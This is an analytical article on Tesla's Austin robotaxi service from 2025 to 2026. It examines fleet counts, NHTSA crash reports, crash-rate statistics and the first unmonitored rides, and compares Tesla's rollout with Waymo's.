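According to Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*, the fleet count comes from people who spot a robotaxi and submit its license plate and at least one photo. Administrators check the submissions for fakes and duplicates. On December 22, Electrek's *Tesla’s Robotaxi project in Austin is much smaller than Musk claims* (2025) reported that the tracker's count was 32 cars. The count misses any car that nobody has reported, but it can also be too high because a car that Tesla has withdrawn may stay in the running total.

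A different method estimates how many cars are on the road at once. McKanna worked out how Tesla's app requests a waiting time and wrote a program that does the same every five minutes for about ten places in the service area. If two places ten miles apart both show a four-minute wait, one car could not reach both in time, so at least two must be working. The site finds the minimum number of cars this way. It then calculates the smallest number of cars that could serve all the sampled places if each car were at one of them. The estimate is the geometric mean of the two numbers, so 2 and 8 would give √(2 × 8) = 4.

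Waiting times are imperfect evidence, because a six-minute wait could mean an idle car six minutes away or a nearby car about to finish a ride. The program also records the service as unavailable whenever the app returns an error or reports high demand, so an "unavailable" record could mean that the cars were parked or that they were fully booked.

In December McKanna told Electrek that Tesla seemed to have fewer than 10 cars out at once. Someone who had watched the depot estimated one to five. McKanna called this speculative. According to his program, the service had been unavailable about 60 percent of the time over the previous week, which Electrek attributed to a shortage of working cars.

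Tesla's mileage figures suggest a busier service. According to Robotaxi Tracker, the company reported 250,000 cumulative miles in Austin by October 22 and 650,000 by January 28, 2026, an average of about 4,080 miles a day over 98 days. Ten cars would have had to average 17 mph day and night, without stopping to charge or wait for riders, and five cars 34 mph. Unless Tesla's total includes other driving, more than ten cars must often have been out, and the December estimate may have reflected a quiet week.

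The Motley Fool's summary of the October earnings call describes the first 250,000 miles as "unsupervised," although every car carrying passengers had a monitor in it.

### Empty cars in December

On December 14, an X user called 420 Bounty Hunter posted a video of a Model Y driving through Austin with nobody visible inside. Musk replied to a repost, "Testing is underway with no occupants in the car." Elluswamy wrote, "And so it begins!" Jalopnik reported both posts.

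Musk did not say in his reply when the tests had begun, how many cars took part, or whether anyone was following the cars or watching remotely. Feder (2025) noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Now Testing Without Safety Drivers* that robotaxis had already been in several crashes with monitors aboard. An empty car puts no passenger at risk, but it can still endanger pedestrians and other drivers.

Passengers first rode without a monitor on January 22, 2026, 39 days after the video appeared. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) called the rides a milestone. Even ten empty cars driving 150 miles a day would have covered only 58,500 miles in those 39 days, too few to establish that the cars were safe.

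## July 2025 to March 2026: crashes with a monitor on board

Tesla reported 17 robotaxi crashes in Austin to NHTSA for July 2025 to March 2026. A safety monitor was on board in every crash, including the two in March, when Tesla was also running a few cars without one. Nobody died, and both reported injuries were minor. Nine of the 17 crashes happened at 2 mph or less.

Until May 2026 the public could see little more than the month, speed and type of each crash, because Tesla withheld its written descriptions. By then journalists had used these data to calculate a rate of one crash per 57,000 miles, which became a common argument against removing the monitors.

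### What the Standing General Order requires

The current version of NHTSA's reporting order took effect on June 16, 2025, six days before the Austin launch. NHTSA defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. If a robotaxi brakes so abruptly that two cars behind it collide, that counts even if the robotaxi touches nothing.

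A crash counts only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A crash can therefore count even if a person had just taken over the driving.

If a crash is reportable only because of property damage, the company has until the 15th of the following month to report it. If the crash meets any of the order's other criteria, such as a hospital visit or a tow, the company has five days. The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story, even if it hasn't checked the facts. NHTSA restated these duties in a May 2026 notice.

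The exemption for damage of $1,000 or less doesn't apply if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. In practice, the order covers nearly every damaging contact that a robotaxi makes, but companies can leave out low-damage crashes in which someone else hit the robotaxi.

Each report has coded fields, such as speed, weather and injuries, followed by a written narrative. In a January 2026 presentation on automated-driving crashes, NHTSA staff said they used both to assign crash types. A company may claim confidentiality for the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA asks companies to keep these claims narrow and to bracket the specific words they want to protect. A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to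 a maximum of about $139 million.

The order does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. NHTSA warns on its web page about the data that the crash counts are not adjusted for mileage, so anyone calculating a crash rate needs mileage figures from another source.

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time under the order (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). In October the agency wrote to Tesla about numerous crashes that had happened "several months or more" before the company reported them (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). The audit covers an estimated 2.6 million Teslas, almost all of them customers' cars, so it is not evidence that Tesla reported the Austin crashes late.

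### The withheld narratives

Tesla claimed confidentiality for the whole narrative of every robotaxi crash. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, it was the only operator of automated cars to do so, while Waymo, Zoox and others gave detailed accounts. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" because competitors could use the descriptions to judge its progress. The redaction mark in the public file showed only that Tesla had made this claim, not that NHTSA had accepted it, according to the agency's guide to the data fields, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025).

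Without the narratives, reporters had to guess from the coded fields, and some of their guesses were unfair to Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* listed a "collision with cyclist" and a "rear collision while backing." In the first crash, a pedicab, a pedal-powered taxi, had clipped the mirror of a robotaxi waiting at a red light. In the second, the other car was backing up. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, described as "most damning" a crash in which a robotaxi going straight hit a fixed object at 17 mph. The robotaxi had hit a curb just after getting a puncture.

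The redactions also kept anyone outside Tesla and NHTSA from seeing that a remote driver had been steering in one of the crashes. The data listed it as a collision with a fixed object at 8 mph that caused a minor injury.

The narratives became public in mid-May 2026, but Tesla had changed course by March. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11687* (2026), a copy of an NHTSA record, includes a note from Tesla that it was removing confidential information from the report on March 20. When Tesla reported the two March crashes in April, it left the narratives open from the start. TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* dated the change to that week in May and described the reasons as unclear. NHTSA's monthly releases ran about a month behind the filings in 2025, and a similar lag would explain why nobody noticed the change until May.

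Tesla did not extend the new openness to its crash reports on the driver-assistance software in customers' cars. Months later, Electrek found that the company still redacted the narratives in virtually all of those reports, which covered nearly 4,000 crashes.

### The 17 crashes

*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026), published on the news site EVwire, gives condensed narratives of all 17 crashes and tags each one by who or what made contact: a third party, the automated car, or a car being driven remotely. The December date below comes from Electrek, while EVwire puts that crash in January.

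| Month | Speed, mph | What happened | Passengers | EVwire's tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 | SUV hits the robotaxi from behind as it creeps forward at a yield sign | None | Third party |
| July 2025 | 8 | Remote driver takes the robotaxi over a curb and into a metal fence | None | Remote driving |
| July 2025 | 0 | SUV rolls into the back of the robotaxi at a red light | None | Third party |
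| September 2025 | 27 | Dog runs into the road and meets the front bumper | None | Robotaxi |
| September 2025 | 6 | Car reversing the wrong way in a parking lot hits the robotaxi's side | None | Third party |
| September 2025 | 6 | Robotaxi hits a metal chain while entering a parking lot | One | Robotaxi |
| September 2025 | 0 | Pedicab clips the robotaxi's mirror at a red light | None | Third party |
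| October 2025 | 18 | Mirror hits a trailer hitch that sticks out into the street | None | Robotaxi |
| November 2025 | 0 | Motor scooter hits the back of the robotaxi at a red light | One | Third party |
| December 2025 | 17 | Tire punctures on uneven pavement, then hits a curb | One | Robotaxi |
| January 2026 | 1 | Robotaxi reverses into a wooden utility pole | None | Robotaxi |
| January 2026 | 2 | Tire touches a curb as the robotaxi backs into a parking space | None | Robotaxi |
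| January 2026 | 4 | Mirror hits a parked tow truck | One | Robotaxi |
| January 2026 | 0 | City bus sideswipes the robotaxi at a red light | Two | Third party |
| January 2026 | 9 | Remote driver hits a construction barricade | None | Remote driving |
| March 2026 | 0 | Car rolls into the back of the robotaxi in a left-turn lane | None | Third party |
| March 2026 | 0 | Pickup truck hits the back of the robotaxi at a stop sign | One | Third party |

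Both injured people were Tesla's monitors. One was in the car that hit the fence. The other, in the first car in the table, later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. Tesla originally filed that crash as property damage only and added the injury and hospital treatment five months later, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles*. The order gives a company until the middle of the next month to report new information like this. Tesla has not made public when the monitor told it about the pain, so it is unclear whether the update was late.

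The table does not include every crash with a monitor on board. Tesla kept monitors in some cars after March, and Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15017* (2026) describes another such crash in April.

Some of the coded fields are wrong or doubtful. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11787* (2026) lists the robotaxi in the crash with the dog as both traveling at 27 mph and "stopped." Tesla lists the car that hit the trailer hitch as towed, which seems unlikely for a damaged mirror. This may be a mistake, because when Tesla refiled its report on the chain crash, it admitted that it had wrongly entered a tow and an air bag deployment.

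The field for the driver or operator is misleading too. NHTSA defines "None" as meaning that no individual is responsible for any part of the driving. Tesla entered "None" for many of the crashes before March, although a monitor was aboard each time, and switched to "In-Vehicle" for the two in March. Anyone sorting the data by that field would count monitored cars as unmonitored. In February EVXL noted that it was unclear whether any of the latest crashes had involved a car without a monitor. The narratives show that none had.

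### Who caused them

EVwire attributed eight crashes to third parties, and the narratives support all eight attributions. The robotaxi was stopped in six of them. In another, it was moving through a parking lot at 6 mph when a car backed toward it out of an entry-only aisle, and the software slowed the robotaxi and steered it away.

The July crash at the yield sign is the least clear. The robotaxi had stopped in a right-turn lane, then crept forward at up to 2 mph while still yielding, and the SUV behind ran into it. A driver who hits the car in front is usually at fault, but Electrek reasonably asked whether overcautious software makes such collisions more likely. A driver who sees the car ahead begin to move may look left for traffic and assume that the car has gone. In at least two other crashes, a vehicle that had stopped behind the robotaxi started moving before the robotaxi did. That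 would fit hesitant software, but inattentive drivers also roll into cars driven by humans.

Other companies' automated cars also get hit often. Espeland (2026) analyzed 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles for NHTSA in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the other vehicle struck the automated one 94 percent of the time.

Responsibility is more mixed in the seven crashes that EVwire attributed to the robotaxi. In one, a dog came from the right as the car approached a green light. The car slowed and steered left, but the dog kept running toward it, and the bumper pushed the dog toward the path of a van. The dog ran away, then turned and ran back toward the street. A careful human driver might have hit it too. In the December crash, uneven pavement punctured the right rear tire. The car slowed to pull over, as a Level 4 system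 should, but hit the corner of a curb as it did so. Both the road and the software contributed to that crash.

In the other five crashes, the robotaxi hit a stationary object, and the software was clearly at fault. The chain crash is typical. The car, carrying a passenger, waited in the center turn lane of a five-lane road until both oncoming lanes were clear, then turned left into a parking lot and hit a metal chain. It had handled the oncoming traffic, which is harder than avoiding a chain. If the chain closed off the entrance, the software had also treated a closed entrance as open.

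In the tow-truck crash, the robotaxi misjudged the width of a gap. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13644* (2026) describes a street with vehicles parked on both sides and little space between them. The robotaxi went ahead at 4 mph and caught its left mirror on the truck's bed. A monitor in the front passenger seat would have been on the wrong side of the car to judge that gap. Electrek suspected that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped in crashes like these. That is plausible for the pole and the truck, but the narratives don't show why the software failed.

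Electrek correctly wrote that most of the crashes "were not the fault of the autonomous system." Even if EVwire was right to tag the robotaxi as at fault in seven of the 17 crashes, the software caused a minority. That does not mean other people caused most of them, because in two of the remaining ten, Tesla's own remote drivers hit things. Other people caused eight, one short of a majority, or nine if the dog is counted. EVwire's wording, that "a good number" involved human drivers at fault, is safer.

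All of this relies on narratives that Tesla wrote and released without video. However, the order lets companies leave out low-cost damage when someone else hits their car, so others may have caused a larger share of all contacts than eight in 17.

### Two crashes under remote driving

The fence crash happened in July 2025, within weeks of the launch. A robotaxi had stopped on the right side of a street and its software did not move the car forward, so the monitor asked Tesla's remote staff for help. A remote driver (a "teleoperator" in Tesla's reports) took control. According to TechCrunch, the driver "gradually increased vehicle speed," turned left toward the other side of the street, went up the curb and hit a metal fence. The car was going 8 mph. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reported that the monitor had minor injuries and did not need hospital treatment.

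In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), the remote driver took over while the car was stationary, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the left front fender and tire. Neither car had passengers. In this record, too, Tesla entered "None" for the driver or operator, which is hard to defend when a person was driving the car remotely.

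Both cars were stopped when remote staff took over, consistent with Tesla's statement to the Senate that remote staff can take direct control only at 2 mph or less. Electrek (2026) later reported a third crash of a remotely driven car, in Houston.

Accounts differ on where the monitors sat. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts them behind the wheel, while *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* puts them in the passenger seat. The passenger seat is more likely for July, because Tesla did not begin moving monitors to the driver's seat until September, and then only for highway trips. At 8 mph a car covers about 12 feet a second, so a monitor who saw it heading for the far curb would have had a few seconds at most to press the stop button. The monitor might well have trusted the remote driver until it was too late to stop the car.

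In both cases the software had stopped the car, which was the safe response, and the people Tesla relied on to get it moving again then drove it into a large, stationary object.

### One crash per 57,000 miles

By February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes, which are all the crashes in the table up to January except the barricade crash. EVXL credits the mileage estimate to Electrek, which extrapolated from roughly 700,000 paid miles through November to 800,000 by mid-January. Dividing 800,000 by 14 gives about one crash per 57,000 miles.

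Fourteen is a small number, and luck could have made it 10 or 20. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur when their underlying rate is constant. If the cars should have λ crashes on average over a given distance, the probability of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The 95 percent interval for λ, the expected number of crashes, runs from 7.65 to 23.5. At 7.65, 14 or more crashes would have a probability of 2.5 percent, as would 14 or fewer at 23.5. Over 800,000 miles, these limits correspond to one crash per 105,000 miles and one per 34,000. If the mileage is right, the data are compatible with any rate in that range.

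The 700,000-mile figure is doubtful. Electrek had earlier read the chart in Tesla's earnings report as showing about 500,000 miles through November, not 700,000. Tesla figures compiled by Robotaxi Tracker put the Austin total at 650,000 miles by January 28. If all these figures describe Austin, the 700,000 is either too high or belongs to a later date, because a running total cannot fall. Using 650,000 miles and all 15 crashes through January, including the barricade crash, the rate is one crash per 43,000 miles, with an interval from 26,000 to 77,000.

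The estimate of 800,000 miles probably does not include miles driven in California, which would distort the crash rate because all 17 crashes were in Austin. Tesla had perhaps four times as many cars in the Bay Area as in Austin at the end of 2025, so a combined total should be far larger than Austin's alone. The estimate exceeds Robotaxi Tracker's Austin figure by only 150,000 miles, and extrapolation is enough to explain the gap.

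A bigger issue is that both EVXL and Gioino describe the 700,000 miles as paid. If that means only miles with a customer on board, the calculation leaves out the driving between rides but still counts crashes with no passenger in the car, which were nine of the 14. If a third of all driving were unpaid, for example, 800,000 paid miles would mean 1.2 million in total, or one crash per 86,000 miles.

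The data don't clearly show whether the service was improving. After one crash each in October and November, Electrek thought it was. Five crashes followed in January, but the cars were also driving more. Based on Robotaxi Tracker's figures, Tesla had eight crashes in its first 250,000 miles, or one per 31,000 miles, and seven in the next 400,000, or one per 57,000. This assumes the October crash came before October 22. If the crash rate had never changed, there would still be about an 18 percent chance of at least eight of the 15 crashes falling in the first 250,000 miles, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck.

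### Comparisons with human drivers

Critics compared the robotaxis' rate of one crash per 57,000 miles with three figures for human drivers. The robotaxis crashed nearly nine times as often as humans at one crash per 500,000 miles, four times as often at one per 229,000, and 3.5 times as often at one per 200,000. Chance does not explain these gaps, since all three figures lie well outside the interval. But each human figure covers a different set of incidents from those Tesla has to report.

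The human figure of one crash per 500,000 miles covers only crashes that reach the police. Most of Tesla's did not, since at least nine of the 14 records name no investigating agency. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13648* (2026), which covers the bus crash, lists the Austin Police Department. Between one and five of the 14 would therefore belong in a police count. That gives a rate between one per 160,000 miles, which is much worse than the human figure, and one per 800,000, which is better. There are too few crashes for either rate to mean much.

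A second problem with the 500,000-mile figure is that it counts a collision between two cars once but includes both cars' miles. It comes from dividing all the miles Americans drive, about 3.2 trillion a year, by roughly 6 million police-reported crashes. Tesla's count, by contrast, includes every crash involving one of its cars. If the average crash involves 1.75 vehicles, the typical car is in a police-reported crash about once every 286,000 miles, and the gap shrinks from nearly nine times to five.

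The comparison is appealing because the 229,000-mile figure, which refers to "minor" collisions, comes from Tesla's own Vehicle Safety Report. EVXL takes the figure to describe typical drivers, while Gioino applies it to American drivers of Teslas. Neither explains how hard an impact has to be to count as minor. The total for human drivers probably doesn't include many events like the one in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13646* (2026), in which a tire touched the corner of a curb at 2 mph, because many people do that while parking and don't report it.

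The third figure, 200,000 miles, is meant to solve this by adding unreported crashes. It is the fairest of the three in principle, but Electrek itself calls the addition an estimate. To match the federal order, it would have to include every scraped mirror and bumped pole in the country, regardless of the cost of the damage.

Comparing Tesla with another company that reports under the same order avoids most of these mismatches. TechSpot put Waymo's rate in NHTSA's records at one crash per 98,600 miles, which is just inside the interval for Tesla. Waymo had that rate without monitors in its cars.

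The largest uncertainty is how many crashes the monitors prevented, which Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* called "an unknown number." The early ride videos allow only a crude estimate. They showed one intervention every 225 miles, which would mean some 3,600 interventions in 800,000 miles. Most of those situations would probably have ended harmlessly without a monitor. But if one in 100 would have ended in a crash, the monitors prevented about 36 crashes, and the software alone would have had 50 instead of 14, or one every 16,000 miles.

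## January to March 2026: how the first unmonitored rides were run

Tesla announced its first passenger rides without a monitor in two posts on X on Thursday, January 22, 2026. In his post, printed in full in Claims Journal (2026), Musk gave the news in one sentence, congratulated the AI team and invited engineers to join it. "Robotaxi rides without any safety monitors are now publicly available in Austin," Elluswamy wrote in the other, as quoted in Briefly's *Tesla launches robotaxi rides without a human chaperone in Austin* (2026). He said Tesla was starting with a few unmonitored cars among the monitored ones, and he expected their share to rise.

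Hawkins (2026) pointed out in *Tesla is finally doing unsupervised robotaxi rides* that Tesla still used a waitlist, so "publicly available" overstated how open the rides were. Neither post stated how many unmonitored cars there were, where they ran or how riders could get one.

Musk's post included a video that a passenger had shot from the back seat at a red light, with nobody in the driver's seat. It came from the X account TSLA99T. Gizmodo (2026) describes the account's owner as a Tesla enthusiast, and Claims Journal as a former Tesla AI engineer. Joe Tegtmeyer, another well-known Tesla fan, also rode that day and revealed that a chase car was following him. Gizmodo could not tell whether TSLA99T had paid for the ride, and asked Tesla whether any paying customers had ridden without a monitor.

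### How a rider got an unmonitored car

On Tesla's earnings call on January 28, Musk said the first unmonitored rides were "paid rides" and "sort of randomly selected," according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). Elluswamy said he thought some customers had taken rides the week before. In its letter to shareholders that day, quoted by Electrek, Tesla said it had removed monitors from customer rides in January "on a limited basis."

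If the selection was random, a customer ordered a ride in the usual way and took whichever kind of car arrived. The app did not always identify the kind correctly. TeslaMagz's *Rider reports Tesla robotaxi with no safety monitor in Austin* describes a trip of about 2.5 miles, for about $6.50, that the app had labeled as supervised even though nobody was in the front seats and no car was following.

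Musk did not say whether Tesla selected from every ride request in Austin or only from requests in places where the unmonitored cars could go. Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxi' status check* (2026), published in mid-February, reported that the unmonitored rides were in a "tiny corridor" along South Congress Avenue and Lamar Street, while the monitored cars had a service area of about 245 square miles. Even if the selection was random, a customer going from north Austin to downtown presumably had no chance of getting an unmonitored car.

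Tesla enlarged the unmonitored zone at the end of March, but until June it still covered only a small part of South Austin, according to Electrek (2026). The cars probably stayed off highways too, because Tesla North's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxis Hit All of Austin in Massive Expansion* (2026) reported that the June expansion opened major highways, including Interstate 35.

Tesla's announcements gave no separate hours for these cars. The Austin service as a whole had nominally run around the clock since December, but it was often unavailable, and Electrek reported that Tesla shut it down when it rained.

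### Why Tesla mixed the two kinds of car

An investor asked on the January call what was holding back the robotaxis. Elluswamy replied that engineers were fixing a "long tail of issues" in the software, meaning the many rare situations that each need attention. Meanwhile, he said, Tesla had enlarged the monitored fleet to learn about running a taxi business, including charging the cars, without waiting for the software to be ready.

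It is sensible to keep monitored cars in service because a company can learn from them where riders want to go, how many chargers it needs and how often the cars get dirty or break down. It can also keep serving the whole city while it tries unmonitored driving on a few streets it knows well. If the unmonitored zone is small, the company can check every intersection in it. Musk told investors that some intersections trouble human drivers too, and that Tesla wanted to be sure its software could handle them in each city.

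Mixing unmonitored cars with monitored ones also limits the damage if new software has a dangerous flaw. One unmonitored car will encounter the flaw less often than 35 will, and the monitors in the other cars may catch it first. Random selection could also make the test fairer. If riders chose their own cars, enthusiasts would fill the unmonitored ones, and they may put up with awkward driving that other customers would report.

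The mix of monitored and unmonitored rides makes the record harder for outsiders to interpret. Tesla told shareholders in January that its robotaxis had driven more than 600,000 paid miles in total, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). Nearly all of those miles must have had an employee aboard, because the unmonitored rides had begun only six days earlier. Mathews (2026) noted in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI* that the number of unmonitored rides was unclear.

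### More than 500 cars, or about 200

On the same call, an investor asked Tesla to confirm a public estimate of 200 robotaxis. Musk replied that the number of cars carrying paying customers was "well over 500 at this point between the Bay Area and Austin." Elluswamy added that the number on the road varied with demand. Musk expected the fleet to roughly double every month. Doubling 500 every month for a year would give about two million, a figure that Electrek later listed among his promises.

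Independent counts were much lower:

| Date in 2026 | Austin | Bay Area | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28 | Over 500 in both areas together | | Musk |
| Mid-February | About 42 | About 160 | Trackers, in Electrek |
| Mid-March | About 35 | No figure | Trackers, in Electrek |
| March 31 | About 42 | About 130 | Electrek |

The February figure for the Bay Area is the difference between the trackers' total of roughly 200 and their Austin count.

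Voronoi's *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Is Nearly 100 Cars in One City* (2026) gives a higher figure for Austin of 85 to 90 cars in February and March. The count draws on a log of every car added to the fleet since the launch, so it probably includes cars that Tesla had since withdrawn.

An official count supports the lower numbers. When Texas began requiring companies to register their automated vehicles in late May, Tesla registered 42 for the whole state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Tesla could have had more in January, but nothing suggests that it had hundreds. If Musk's figure was right, more than 450 of the cars must have been in the Bay Area, about three times as many as the trackers found. The trackers may have missed many cars there, or Musk may have counted every car that had ever carried a customer.

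The fleet of about 500 included the Bay Area cars, which had a Tesla employee in the driver's seat, so even if that figure is accurate, it can't be used to work out how many cars ran without one. This is easy to miss because the summary at the top of MarketBeat's transcript mentions the unsupervised Austin rides and the whole fleet in the same sentence.

### A single unmonitored car at a time

Tesla gave no number for the unmonitored cars beyond Elluswamy's "a few." In mid-March, Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) reported that only one was operating at a time. The headline goes further than the article, since Tesla could have had several such cars and run one at a time. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* (2026) later reported that Robotaxi Tracker had identified eight unmonitored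 cars in Austin in all, but had seen only four of them in the previous 30 days. Both reports could be correct if Tesla rotated a handful of cars through a small zone.

Even the monitored cars were hard to get. In mid-February, Electrek reported that the Austin service had been available only 19 percent of the time over the previous 48 hours. McKanna (2026), in *Weekly Wait-Time Data Update (Feb 20, 2026)*, then recorded lower availability and slightly longer waits in Austin than the week before.

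One car driving 150 miles a day from January 22 to March 31 would have covered only about 10,000 miles. Tesla reported no crash of an unmonitored car in that period, but 10,000 miles without a crash would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the crash rate was below one every 3,300 miles. The monitored cars crashed about once every 57,000 miles, so the unmonitored cars could have had a crash rate many times higher without anyone being able to tell.

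### David Moss's 54 failed attempts

David Moss was known among Tesla fans for driving 10,000 miles on FSD without intervening. After the announcement, he traveled to Austin to find an unmonitored robotaxi, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026). Five days after Musk's post, Moss wrote on X that he had taken "42 Tesla Robotaxi Rides" and had "42 L's," or losses. By the next night, he had taken 54 rides without finding an unmonitored car. Gizmodo reproduced both posts.

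Gizmodo concluded that all 42 cars had a supervisor behind the wheel, but Moss's post supports only that he had taken five rides in a row with the supervisor in the driver's seat. He wrote that on every ride he saw four or five cars "mapping the area" that could have been carrying customers. Tesla may have been checking streets before opening them to unmonitored cars, though Moss was guessing at what the cars he saw were doing.

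His results allow a simple test of "a few." If a fraction p of rides is unmonitored and each ride is an independent draw, the chance of n monitored rides in a row is (1 − p)^n. With three unmonitored cars in a fleet of 35, all equally likely to turn up, the probability of 54 monitored rides in a row is less than 1 percent. With one unmonitored car, it is about 21 percent. Moss's experience would therefore have been unlikely if several unmonitored cars were as likely to pick him up as the rest of the fleet. He could easily have missed them if they were parked for most of the week, or if many of his trips were outside the corridor.

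An ice storm hit Austin days after the announcement, and Tesla shut down the service for several days. Electrek reported on January 28 that no rider had described an unmonitored ride since the announcement, although the service had restarted. The same day, Elluswamy told investors that the unmonitored service "continues today." Both statements could be true if very few rides were taking place or the passengers didn't post about them.

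According to Electrek's February article, Moss took 58 rides over a week before he found an unmonitored car, a success rate of one in about 59, or 1.7 percent. This is only one person's experience, but Moss is a Tesla fan and still published his failures.

### How Waymo removed its drivers

Hawkins saw some similarity to Waymo's early years, when it also started with a few monitored cars and a waitlist. Waymo's first ride on public roads with only the passenger in the car also took place in Austin, in October 2015. The passenger was Steve Mahan, who is blind, and the car was a small prototype with a top speed of 25 mph, according to Waymo (2020). Waymo's regular driverless service began much later, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

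| Step | Waymo, Phoenix area | Tesla, Austin |
|---|---|---|
| First public riders, with an employee ready to intervene | April 2017 | June 2025 |
| Tests with nobody in the front seats | October 2017, with an employee in the back | December 2025, with the car empty |
| Earlier miles with a human backup | 3.5 million, across 20 US cities | Under 650,000 robotaxi miles in Austin |
| First passengers without a human backup in the car | By December 2018 | January 22, 2026 |
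| Driverless rides offered to the public | October 8, 2020 | January 22, 2026, in a few cars and with a waitlist |

Waymo removed its drivers gradually. Krisher (2017), in *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers*, reported that the first Phoenix-area tests without drivers began on October 19, 2017, with only an employee in the back seat. Waymo (2017) announced the tests 19 days later and said they involved "a subset" of its fleet. Korosec (2017), in *Google’s Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, reported about 100 minivans without drivers. That may have been the size of the whole local fleet, so Waymo's early numbers call for the same caution as Tesla's.

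Accounts also differ on when Waymo's passengers first rode without a driver. Claims Journal dates the first driverless rides to late 2018. When the paid service began that December, trained drivers supervised the cars, though some early riders had already taken driverless trips, according to Waymo (2018). Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers* dates the driverless service for a few hundred selected customers to the summer of 2019.

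Waymo then ran a mixed fleet for more than a year. In early 2020 it gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5 to 10 percent, or 50 to 200, were driverless. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 65,000 driverless miles in the Phoenix area from January 2019 to September 2020, an average of about 100 miles a day, which one car could drive. Tesla's use of a single unmonitored car at a time was therefore not unusually cautious for a company at this stage.

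Waymo, however, had done far more monitored driving beforehand. Its cars drove 6.1 million miles with trained operators in the Phoenix area in 2019 alone, on the same roads the driverless cars used. Those roads had speed limits of up to 45 mph, and the driverless cars ran day and night except in heavy rain, dust storms and other bad weather. By October 2020 they covered 50 square miles, according to Newser's *Waymo Launches Fully Driverless Ride Service* (2020).

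Tesla responds that it also learns from its customers' cars. Hawkins cited the company's figure of 7.4 billion miles driven with FSD but said it was not comparable to Waymo's driverless miles, because FSD requires constant supervision. The software can still learn about rare situations from customers' driving, but as evidence of safety, those miles have the same weakness as the monitored robotaxi rides, because a person was supervising the car.

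Waymo also estimated what would have happened without its operators by simulating the few seconds after each takeover as if the software had stayed in control. It used a model of human reactions to predict whether other road users would have braked or swerved. Schwall and colleagues reported 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones that the operators were estimated to have prevented, for a combined rate of one per 130,000 miles. These counts included even trivial contacts, such as a pedestrian walking into a parked car.

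These are a company's figures about its own cars, and the simulations depend on its own model. Phoenix suburbs may also be easier to drive in than Austin. But the method can estimate how many crashes monitors prevented, which Tesla's crash record doesn't show. Tesla has published no such estimate for Austin.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a formal decision before each new deployment. Executives from the safety, engineering and product teams approve a specific software version for a specific vehicle, area and use, and the review is most detailed when Waymo removes the operator. On the January call, Musk described a looser approach for customers' cars, in which Tesla would reduce driver monitoring in proportion to the safety of each FSD release.

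The public learned about Tesla's rides from the riders within hours. Waymo's early driverless passengers had signed non-disclosure agreements, so they could not post a daily tally as Moss did.

### Caution or publicity

Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* gave two possible explanations on the day of the announcement. Tesla might be gathering data carefully before expanding, or it might want to claim it has unsupervised robotaxis while keeping monitors in nearly all its cars. Electrek leaned toward the publicity explanation but suspected the truth was "somewhere in between."

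The small zone and the small number of cars are consistent with Tesla being cautious. Elluswamy said at the start that there would be only a few unmonitored cars, and Musk told investors that Tesla wanted no injuries or serious accidents. Waymo had also begun with very little driverless driving. Tesla continued the rides after the earnings call and enlarged the zone on March 31, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted publicity in January.

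The timing is the main evidence that the announcement was made for publicity. Musk made it six days before Tesla's earnings call, and no rider reported getting an unmonitored car for the rest of that week. But he had also promised to remove the monitors by the end of 2025 and was already three weeks late, so the missed deadline alone could explain the timing.

Musk's answer on the call is harder to reconcile with caution. Asked when FSD would be completely unsupervised, he replied, "it is 100% unsupervised," and cited the Austin cars. At the time, a fan trying to get a car without a monitor had taken more than 40 rides without success. Gizmodo suspected that Tesla was giving previews to loyal influencers. The two known riders on the first day fit that suspicion, but random assignment could have produced the same result if enthusiasts ordered most of the rides.

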